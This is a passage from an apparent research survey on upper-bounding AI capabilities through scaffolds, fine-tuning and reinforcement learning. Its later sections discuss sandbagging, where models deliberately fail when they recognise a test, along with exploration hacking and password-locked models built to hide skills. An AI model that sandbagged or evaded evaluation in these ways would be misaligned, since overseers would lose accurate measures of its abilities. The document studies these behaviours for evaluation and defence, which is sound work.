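By 2026, AI companies had put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, but METR was still measuring most of its time horizons with general-purpose ones. The 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that METR didn't test Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter who referred to METR as "we" replied that it had tested both.

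The fullest of these tests is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by Nikola Jurkovic. With Claude Opus 4.5, he compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. With GPT-5, he compared Codex with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. When he resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

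Jurkovic checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens, but raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. He also found mistakes that suggest a mismatch between scaffold and test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for interactive use, in which a person often checks the work, whereas the agents in this test worked alone. He thought minor changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains.

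The choice of comparisons may also have favoured METR's scaffolds. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Each commercial product was therefore compared with whichever of the two seemed to suit the model better.

McFadyen and colleagues cite Jurkovic's study, among others, to support the claim that custom scaffolds and elicitation effort "can substantially shift measured capability". But the study's results for these two models are evidence against that claim. Neither study puts an upper limit on what someone could gain by building a scaffold for one particular attack. Jurkovic's study compared existing, general-purpose coding scaffolds on one set of tasks, and newer models have since replaced both of those it tested. McFadyen and colleagues used a single ReAct-style scaffold and tried neither adaptive branching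 nor searches guided by a program that checks answers.

### Scaffolds built by other models

AI models can now write scaffolds themselves, which lets researchers compare many more designs. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a "builder" model write a scaffold for a weaker "target" model in each of 72 runs, without changing the target's weights. The tasks came from four collections of questions about what people in a described situation believe, want or will do. The builder tested and revised its scaffold using 195 of these questions and their answers. The researchers then ran the final version on 3,900 questions.

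The target in 57 of the runs was GPT-5.4-mini. Scores are averages over the four collections.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only a naive prompt | 48.8% |
| Built by Grok-0.1 (average of 3 runs) | 56.3% |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself (average of 6 runs) | 68.1% |
| Average of all 57 runs | 76.3% |
| Built by GPT-5.5 (average of 6 runs) | 87.5% |
| Best single run | 91.2% |
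| Designed by people | 93.9% |

Repeated builds by the same model are draws from a distribution, so an evaluator could use them to forecast the best of the next hundred, but the forecast would apply only to that builder. Three scaffolds by Grok-0.1 can't be used to predict what GPT-5.5 could build, and none of the 57 automatic scaffolds did as well as the human-designed one. Results also improved with the builder's reasoning effort. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, the average score rose from 71.1% at the lowest setting to 85.6% at the highest. Any limit based on today's builders could therefore become outdated when better ones arrive.

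The gains look large partly because the starting scores were poor. On one collection of two-option questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2% with the naive prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing. All 57 scaffolds enforced a strict answer format, which can recover answers that a scorer would otherwise reject.

In some cases, the scaffold also supplied part of the ability. The best builders found that fixed rules could answer the questions in a collection called BigToM, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on it. That score is little evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do. But GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points from scaffolds it built for itself, half of what it gained from GPT-5.5's, so a large gain required the 195 answers but not a stronger model's help.

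Qian and colleagues also had five of the builders write scaffolds for a stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash. Its score rose by 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders, and fell slightly on two of the four collections. The gain on one model is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another, even with the same builder and questions.

### How the choice of unit changes the bound

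An evaluator who applies a measured gain to a different task has to decide what stays constant. If the model completes a dangerous task 2% of the time with the basic scaffold, the simplest choice is to add the 8 percentage points from METR's increase (30% to 38%), which gives 10%.

The evaluator could also assume that the scaffold multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor. The odds are 0.429 at 30% and 0.613 at 38%, an increase by a factor of 1.43. At 2% the odds are 0.0204, and multiplying them by 1.43 gives 0.0292, a success rate of 2.8%. Statisticians call this a shift in log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm. Alternatively, the evaluator could assume that the scaffold multiplies the success rate by 38/30, or the failure rate by 62/70.

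| What stays constant | Success rate, starting from 2% | Chance of a success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the success rate rises | 2.5% | 40% |
| Shift in log-odds | 2.8% | 44% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10% | 88% |
| Factor by which the failure rate falls | 13.2% | 94% |

Without any gain, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 33%. The same measurement can therefore imply that the better scaffold hardly matters or that it makes success likely. Pimpale and colleagues report a larger gap, from 33% to 62.2%, for which adding points gives a success rate of 31% per attempt and shifting log-odds gives 6.4%.

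Adding a fixed number of percentage points can't be right in general, because an 8-point gain would raise a task solved 95% of the time to 103%. Log-odds avoid this problem, and they are the natural unit if a better scaffold acts like a fixed increase in ability that raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. Even then, the log-odds of the average success rate can rise much less than the log-odds on each task.

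Suppose 71% of the tasks in a test are hard and the model solves each of them 2% of the time, while the other 29% are easy and it solves each of them 98% of the time. Its average success rate is about 30%. If a scaffold raises that average to 38%, nearly all of the gain has to come from the hard tasks, because the easy ones have almost no room to improve. To produce this gain, the scaffold would have to multiply the odds of success on every task by about seven, which would raise the success rate on each hard task from 2% to about 12.6%. Adding the 8-point gain to 2% would give only 10%, and applying the log-odds shift between the two averages would give only 2.8%. An evaluator who prefers log-odds should therefore estimate the shift from results on individual tasks.

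If a model never succeeds at a task in testing, multiplying its success rate leaves it at zero, so the evaluator can apply the gain to the upper limit instead. After 20 failures the limit is 13.9%, and multiplying the odds by 1.43 raises it to 18.8%. This still assumes that the scaffold brings an ordinary improvement. If the model failed only because it had no web browser, adding one could take it from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding, which no conversion of an average gain would predict.

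### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements on benchmarks that use different scales. They express each one as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the *compute-equivalent gain*. The calculation has four steps:

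1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that developers would need to reach the second result without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a better scaffold helps as much as training with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could usually give only a lower limit on the gain. For example, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt on the Codex programming problems. They estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain is more than 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Most of the improvements they surveyed, which also included new tools, prompts and fine-tuning, had a gain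 above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20.

The definition assumes that developers trained each model as efficiently as possible for its compute, and that performance rises with compute in a known way. It applies only within one family of models. The third step can require a long extrapolation. For LATS on a question-answering benchmark, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 400 by extending a line through two data points, and they call this estimate very uncertain.

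The result depends on how strongly the benchmark responds to training compute, as well as on the scaffold. Suppose the odds of success rise by a constant factor r with every tenfold increase in compute. If a scaffold multiplies the odds by s, then

log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain) = log s / log r

The improvement from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified multiplied the odds of solving a task by 3.34. The compute-equivalent gain is 7.4 if tenfold compute quadruples the odds, and 55 if it only doubles them.

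An evaluator who applies the gain to a dangerous task also needs to know how success on that task responds to compute. With a gain of 7.4 and a success rate of 2%, the forecast is 6.4% if tenfold compute quadruples the odds of success on the dangerous task too, the same as from shifting log-odds. If tenfold compute instead multiplies the odds by 30, the forecast is 28%.

Both forecasts assume that the gain is the same on the two tasks, which is often false. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on some factual and mathematical benchmarks and none in translation. The gain can also change with the model. Step-by-step prompting typically helped larger models more, but the estimated gains were smaller with more recent models and different datasets. Davidson and colleagues consider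 the measure meaningless when the model can't do the task at all without the scaffold, which may be the case that matters most to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. One example is an agent that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments.

### Choosing the best scaffold on the test tasks

Evaluators often try several scaffolds and report the best score, which tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each gives the model a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. A single score then has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the ten scores will average about 37%. The evaluator would report a 7-point gain where none exists, nearly as large as METR's 8-point gain.

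The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure it once on another that nobody used during its development. METR did this in 2024, and left some tasks out of its final test because its developers had already worked with them. Qian and colleagues could measure the size of the bias. The best score that a builder reached on its 195 practice questions was on average 2.1 points higher than the final score, and 4.8 points higher for scaffolds by GPT-5.5. (The 3,900 final questions seem to include the 195, but this would change the difference by only about a twentieth.)

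An inflated score makes an upper bound more cautious, but the choice of scaffold can also make the bound too low. The scaffold that scores highest on ordinary tasks may not be the one that would do best on the dangerous task, so the evaluator may discard the better one.

It also matters how different the held-out tasks are. In the study by Qian and colleagues, a set of rules written for BigToM questions passed the final test because it worked on other BigToM questions, but it would be useless on any other kind of question. To find out whether a gain carries over to new kinds of task, an evaluator has to hold out whole families of tasks. Even then, the result fairly measures one chosen scaffold but sets no limit on what the model could do with scaffolds that nobody has built.

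### The dispute over untapped gains

Researchers disagree about how much current models could still gain from better scaffolds and other elicitation. Those who expect large gains point out that people discovered most of GPT-3's abilities after its release. Competing developers also move on to the next model before they have explored the last one, and they put much more work into coding agents, which earn them a lot of money, than into agents that run a shop or operate a graphical browser. If nobody can name the missing improvement today, that is weak evidence that none exists, since few people three years ago could have listed today's methods.

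Those who expect small gains reply that developers now do much of the elicitation themselves, by training models on agent tasks and rewarding success. In its 2024 experiment, METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points and METR's own scaffold work added 8. Its 2026 comparison showed no clear benefit from scaffolds that companies had optimised for their own models. On this view, a model that can't fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code usually fails because it reasons poorly, and a scaffold can do little to improve that. Some sceptics also discount scaffolds with detailed instructions for one task, because the person who wrote the instructions did part of the work.

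That last argument is reasonable for judging how capable a model is by itself, but much weaker for bounding misuse. A skilled attacker can also write detailed instructions, so such scaffolds belong in E whenever the reference actor has the necessary knowledge. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which set-ups to count.

The measured results conflict less than the two positions do. The small gains came from general-purpose scaffolds used with models that already had good post-training. The large gains came from scaffolds that people or models designed for a specific kind of task, often with a weak starting point. For example, Project Naptime's large gain on buffer overflows came from a scaffold for finding software vulnerabilities. An attacker would build something similar, so the small gains from general-purpose scaffolds are the wrong basis for a bound on cyberattacks.

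One proposal for a rough bound is to assume that better elicitation could make the model as good at messy, neglected tasks as it already is at the tasks developers train on most heavily. This is cautious if training has already brought out nearly everything the model can do on the heavily trained tasks. But the evaluator still has to match neglected tasks to trained tasks of equal difficulty, and the bound would be too low if the model had unusually strong abilities in a neglected area.

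Evaluators can also get evidence on this dispute from older models. They could give the best model from a year ago the best scaffolds available now and compare it with a current model in a simple scaffold. If the older model comes close, its original tests missed much of what it could do. If it stays far behind, a year of scaffold development added little to that model, though a scaffold nobody has thought of yet could still add more.

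## Fine-tuning, and models that hold back

Unlike a better scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Evaluators who want to bound what a model could do use fine-tuning in two ways. They train a model on a dangerous kind of task to see what other people could get the model to do by training it the same way. They also train a model that did badly on a test to see whether it was holding back.

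### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, so for a model with public weights, E has to include fine-tuned versions that the developer never released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI built and tested the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b it could before publishing the model's weights.

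Their reference actor has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't create a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers stood in for this actor and used the company's best reinforcement learning (RL) methods. In RL, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then made a biology version, trained to answer specialist questions using a web browser, and a cybersecurity version, trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

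The biology version improved on many benchmarks, partly because it answered questions that the released model refuses. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four internal benchmarks and trailed it on the other three. The two scored about the same on external tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. The biology version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had created training data for that skill.

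Fine-tuning achieved less in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to act as an agent.

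They also fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and estimated from it that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. This forecast has the usual weaknesses of relying on a fitted curve. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

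According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known threats. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" and the fine-tuned versions did no better overall. But the strength of that support depends on how accurate o3's rating is and how good the tests are, and most of the tests use harmless questions as proxies for dangerous ones.

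It also depends on OpenAI having trained the model at least as well as anyone else will. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why OpenAI may not have done so. The training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, and the scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered biological material from the model's initial training data, and further training could restore some of that knowledge. However, the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the biological data in the same way, which suggests that such training would not bring quick gains.

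Few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods of 2025, so the study gives a credible bound on what the actor it describes could do with those methods. The bound doesn't cover a richer actor or methods discovered later.

### A possible ceiling on reinforcement learning

Worst-case training is expensive, and its results cover only the training methods that someone tried. Sampling a model many times before RL would give a cheaper bound if RL could not raise the model's score above the share of problems it solves at least once in those samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current RL methods do have this ceiling.

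In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. One view is that RL therefore makes a model more reliable at problems that the *base model*, the version before RL, could already solve with enough attempts, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. If so, the trained model's success rate on one attempt could never exceed the base model's pass@k for some large k.

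Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

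The base models' successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that a base model had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, a base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The trained model's answers were also among those the base model was most likely to write, although this check used only two problems.

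*Distillation*, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked answers, did exceed the ceiling. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts. The proposed bound therefore doesn't hold when someone can train a model on better answers than its own.

Where the ceiling held, it was far above what RL achieved. With six RL algorithms, the base model's pass@256 was 43 to 44 percentage points higher than the trained model's pass@1. A developer who used pass@256 to predict the result of RL would have greatly overestimated it every time. Overestimating is safe for an upper bound, but it would also raise many false alarms.

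### Gains beyond the base model

Training on one problem can help a model solve another, and the argument for a ceiling leaves this out because it treats each problem separately. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts, too rarely for any feasible test to detect. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the trained model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time, even if it never solved that problem during training. The results of Yue and colleagues are evidence that such gains were rare in the models they tested, but nothing about RL rules them out.

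*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites a formal version of the argument, a result that standard RL can't make a model produce an answer whose initial probability was exactly zero. This rules out almost no answers, because language models normally give every possible text some probability above zero. The practical limit comes from sampling, since training can't directly reinforce a correct answer that is too rare to appear in the samples.

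*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. RL often samples only eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which corresponds to a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer. By contrast, raising the success rate from zero to 0.1% on a problem the model never solves raises its pass@256 from zero to 23%. The claim that more training can't noticeably help after one success in eight is slightly overstated, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes yield a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%.

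They tested this on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. Chance alone would produce some of these changes. If the success rate on a problem stays at 0.3%, the model has a 46% chance of failing all of 256 attempts and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

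An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is harder to explain by chance. When they trained a model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The training had no correct answers to reinforce, so it could only make wrong answers less likely.

Two other papers help to explain the conflicting results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before a correct answer appears in the sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models trained with its method have higher pass@256 than their base models, but the method includes guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's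 limit. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that RL adds nothing by itself, though it matters for a bound on misuse because an outside actor may also have a teacher.

The survey also cites ProRL, a study that found lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaus on others. The survey attributes many of the apparent contradictions in this literature to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

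Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in RL but had one by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

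By late 2026, good evidence supported a modest version of the original finding. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and often loses some of its rarest successes. But base-model pass@256 is not a safe upper bound, because at least one method has exceeded it without a teacher. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would exceed the base model's limit, and suggested that agents which interact with an environment over many turns might do so, but they tested neither possibility.

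Because of the lost coverage, someone who plans to make hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model than with the trained one. If the reference actor can obtain both, the evaluator needs to run the many-attempt test on both.

### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

With enough data and compute, fine-tuning can teach a model skills it never had, so a bound on what others could train it to do has to assume limits on their resources. How much those limits matter depends on whether the skill is already in the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a model hiding a skill and a model lacking it can score the same before training. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out the hidden skill, but teaching a missing one takes much more information.

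They propose a way to measure this information. The loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions, or −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. If the training data contain n examples, then

excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

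Suppose a model guesses among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and fine-tuning on 100 questions reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 87%. If the loss drops to 0.2 after a single example, the losses add up to 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. That is an excess of 1.8 bits over the 20 bits they would total if every question had the final loss. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, it averages 1.1 bits and totals 110, an excess of 90 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, but the model absorbed fifty times as much information in the slower one.

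*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to bring out the skill. An early drop in loss can mislead, because the model may only have learned the answer format. The measure is also an average over all inputs, so a dangerous skill that matters on only a few inputs would barely affect it.

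Another way to tell the two cases apart is to limit how many of the model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, the same S-shape used for token budgets. The curve's upper end is the score after one full fine-tune, and a different dataset might produce a higher score.

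*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the same idea to look for behaviours a model already has. Google's Gemma 3 27B was known to express emotional distress. The researchers fine-tuned it to do so through a small add-on to its weights, and updating 5% of the add-on's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. They had to update at least 25% of them to teach it two unrelated habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

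*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines a model's reachable performance as the score it can attain from a given starting point with a given training budget, and proposes testing it using RL with random rewards. These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on something already in the model. The result is a lower bound on what training could reach, since an actor who can check answers would use real rewards.

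On some tasks, models score close to chance until they reach a certain level of general capability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) finds that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the amount of training data affects how much weaker they can be. Researchers can use this to predict when future models will show the ability without fine-tuning. The finding also means that a chance-level score with ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how the same model would perform after fine-tuning, especially if slightly stronger models already have the ability.

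### Why sandbagging defeats sampling bounds

Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task 60% of the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. After 300 failures, the exact 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1%, and more attempts would bring the limit closer to zero. The calculation is correct, but it applies to the model's behaviour in the test, and the model will behave differently in use.

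The other methods fail for the same reason. A beta-binomial fit describes the spread of success rates under test conditions, a tail fit describes the test prompts' scores, and a plateau in a token curve may only show how long the model held back. All assume that test results and later behaviour come from the same distribution, or from distributions with a known relationship. A sandbagging model breaks this assumption, and the counts alone can't reveal it, because a model that won't do the task produces the same failures as one that can't.

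In his post for Redwood Research, Clymer considers whether the developer could deal with this by arguing that the model isn't sandbagging, or by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task to remove any sandbagging. He thought the models available then were not capable of targeted sandbagging, but developers have to make that judgement again for each new model.

He suggests three kinds of evidence for it. The model may be unable to work out how to sandbag when asked. Its scores may follow the trend set by smaller models, which would be hard to fake. It may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models that aren't sandbagging usually do. This evidence is weaker for unusual skills. For example, nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal activity to fool a monitor, so a low score wouldn't look suspicious.

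### Clymer's argument for fine-tuning

To use fine-tuning as a remedy, the developer trains the model on one set of dangerous tasks and tests it on another. The sampling methods can then be applied to the trained model's results. The bound holds for the original model if the trained version does at least as well in the test as the original would do in deployment. Clymer breaks the argument for this into three premises:

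1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance.
3. When the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it.

A developer might defend the premise about matching tasks by assigning tasks to the two sets at random. With many tasks, any habit of sandbagging would then show up in both sets. But a developer may have only ten dangerous tasks. If the model sandbags on just one of them, such as secretly cooperating with another model, a random split into halves has a 50% chance of leaving that task out of training. Developers may also separate the two sets on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the skill being tested. The model might then hold back only on the test tasks.

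Training on human demonstrations creates a further mismatch, because the model reads human text in training but its own output in the test. A model may be able to tell the two apart, so it could predict the demonstrations accurately in training and still underperform in the test. Clymer's suggestions include mixing human and model text unpredictably in the demonstrations, and watching for a widening gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

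Training penalizes underperformance only if the people providing grades or demonstrations know what good performance looks like. Graders may accept a mediocre answer if they can't imagine a better one, and people can't demonstrate skills they lack. A human expert can spend a week on a task that takes an AI agent five minutes, so Clymer thinks the problem may become serious only with highly superhuman models. But a model can surpass people at one narrow skill much sooner. It may also work best in a way that no person would demonstrate. For example, on METR's RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate those experts might make them worse.

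Clymer argues plausibly for the premise that training removes what it punishes. Sandbagging requires reasoning such as "this is a test, so I should do badly", and training can lower the loss by removing that reasoning. "Don't sandbag" is also a simple rule, and models learn simple rules from few examples.

Clymer nevertheless lists several ways this could fail. Good demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may have too few. Training barely penalises a model that sandbags very rarely, so the habit may survive, even though a single success could be dangerous. Some abilities might not come from training at all. For instance, a future model might learn on the job for a month at a time because shorter-term learning happened to generalise, and developers might have no training method that could bring this out. A very advanced model might even interfere with its own training, although Clymer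 doubts this is easy.

RL adds a problem called *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying the approaches that would work, so training never reinforces them. The same sampling limit is behind the supposed base-model ceiling, but there correct answers are rare because the model is bad at the task rather than because it avoids them. Clymer thinks people could often counter exploration hacking by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it really does so.

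### Tests on models trained to hide a skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning removes sandbagging, using models that the researchers had trained to hide skills. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. Because they knew the model's score with the password, they could measure how much of the skill each method recovered.

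They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long texts, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One of the researchers says in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight demonstrations were enough on MATH. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is only one letter and so carries at most 2 bits of information.

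Demonstrations from part of the locked domain usually unlocked the rest, sometimes even when different parts had different passwords. This supports Clymer's hope that training on some tasks will remove sandbagging on others. However, training on problems from a domain outside the lock was not very effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but often stayed well below their hidden ability, no matter how many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

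They also tried RL without good demonstrations, using only a signal of whether each answer was correct. In each of the 50 rounds of their simplest method, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. RL recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model so bad at mathematics that correct answers seldom appeared. When the locked model imitated random text, RL recovered nothing.

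These results show how a thorough sandbagger could defeat RL. If the model lets only 1 answer in 100,000 be correct, the 32,000 answers in those 50 rounds have a 27% chance of including a correct one. Without one, the evaluator would see a flat training curve and might conclude that the model lacks the skill. A few expert demonstrations would solve this problem, if an expert can do the task.

Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons their tests may have been too easy. They had added the lock by fine-tuning, which often makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. In another experiment, tiny models (18 million parameters) that had learned the lock during their initial training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though that was still not much. The researchers had also trained the locked models to be especially good at the hidden tasks, which may make those skills easier to bring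 back than a skill that a model hides for its own reasons.

Later researchers have built models with stronger locks. One technique, circuit breaking, trains a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model with both kinds of lock resisted prompting on programming tasks but not fine-tuning. The paper also cites work from 2026 that used only a weaker model's supervision to recover almost all of the hidden performance of password-locked models and of models prompted to underperform. The weaker model first provided annotated examples and then acted as the judge in RL. This result is encouraging for cases where no expert can provide demonstrations.

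*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects, however, that researchers have tested these methods on models not built to resist them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) partly addresses this by testing its method on a circuit-broken model as well as a password-locked one. It also sets up the method without the password, since an evaluator who had the password would not need to elicit anything.

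All these successes involve models that people had trained or instructed to underperform, and natural sandbagging may work differently. Clymer thinks a varied set of examples could largely answer this objection, because his argument implies that the mechanism of sandbagging shouldn't matter much.

A high score after fine-tuning doesn't always show whether the model had been sandbagging. If the score jumps after one demonstration, the model probably already had the skill, whereas a slow rise over thousands of examples suggests that the model learned it during training. In either case, the evaluator can use the higher score for an upper bound on capability. A score that stays low is harder to interpret, because the model may have a skill that no known method can bring out. Stress tests can't rule this out, since they check only whether a method recovers skills that the researchers already know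 the model has.

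## From a measured gap to a safety margin

A developer tests a model for a few days or weeks and then uses or sells it for months. The decision to go ahead depends on what people will get out of the model during those months, which no test can observe in advance. To get from "the test stayed below the danger threshold" to "no reference actor will cross it before the next test", an evaluator needs five premises:

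1. The test tasks represent the danger.
2. The evaluators match the reference actor in skill, budget and access.
3. The model tried.
4. Elicitation methods improve no faster than the evaluators assume.
5. The scorer is sound.

A safety margin can make up for moderate errors in most of these assumptions. For example, if the evaluators are somewhat worse at elicitation than the attacker, a wide enough margin keeps the conclusion true. But no margin is enough if the model hid an ability completely or the test tasks are unrelated to the danger, because the measured score then doesn't indicate how far the model is from the threshold.

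### Whether the tasks represent the danger

METR bases much of its risk assessment on the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software could therefore have a 40-hour horizon in a more dangerous field, and evaluators could not tell this from the software test.

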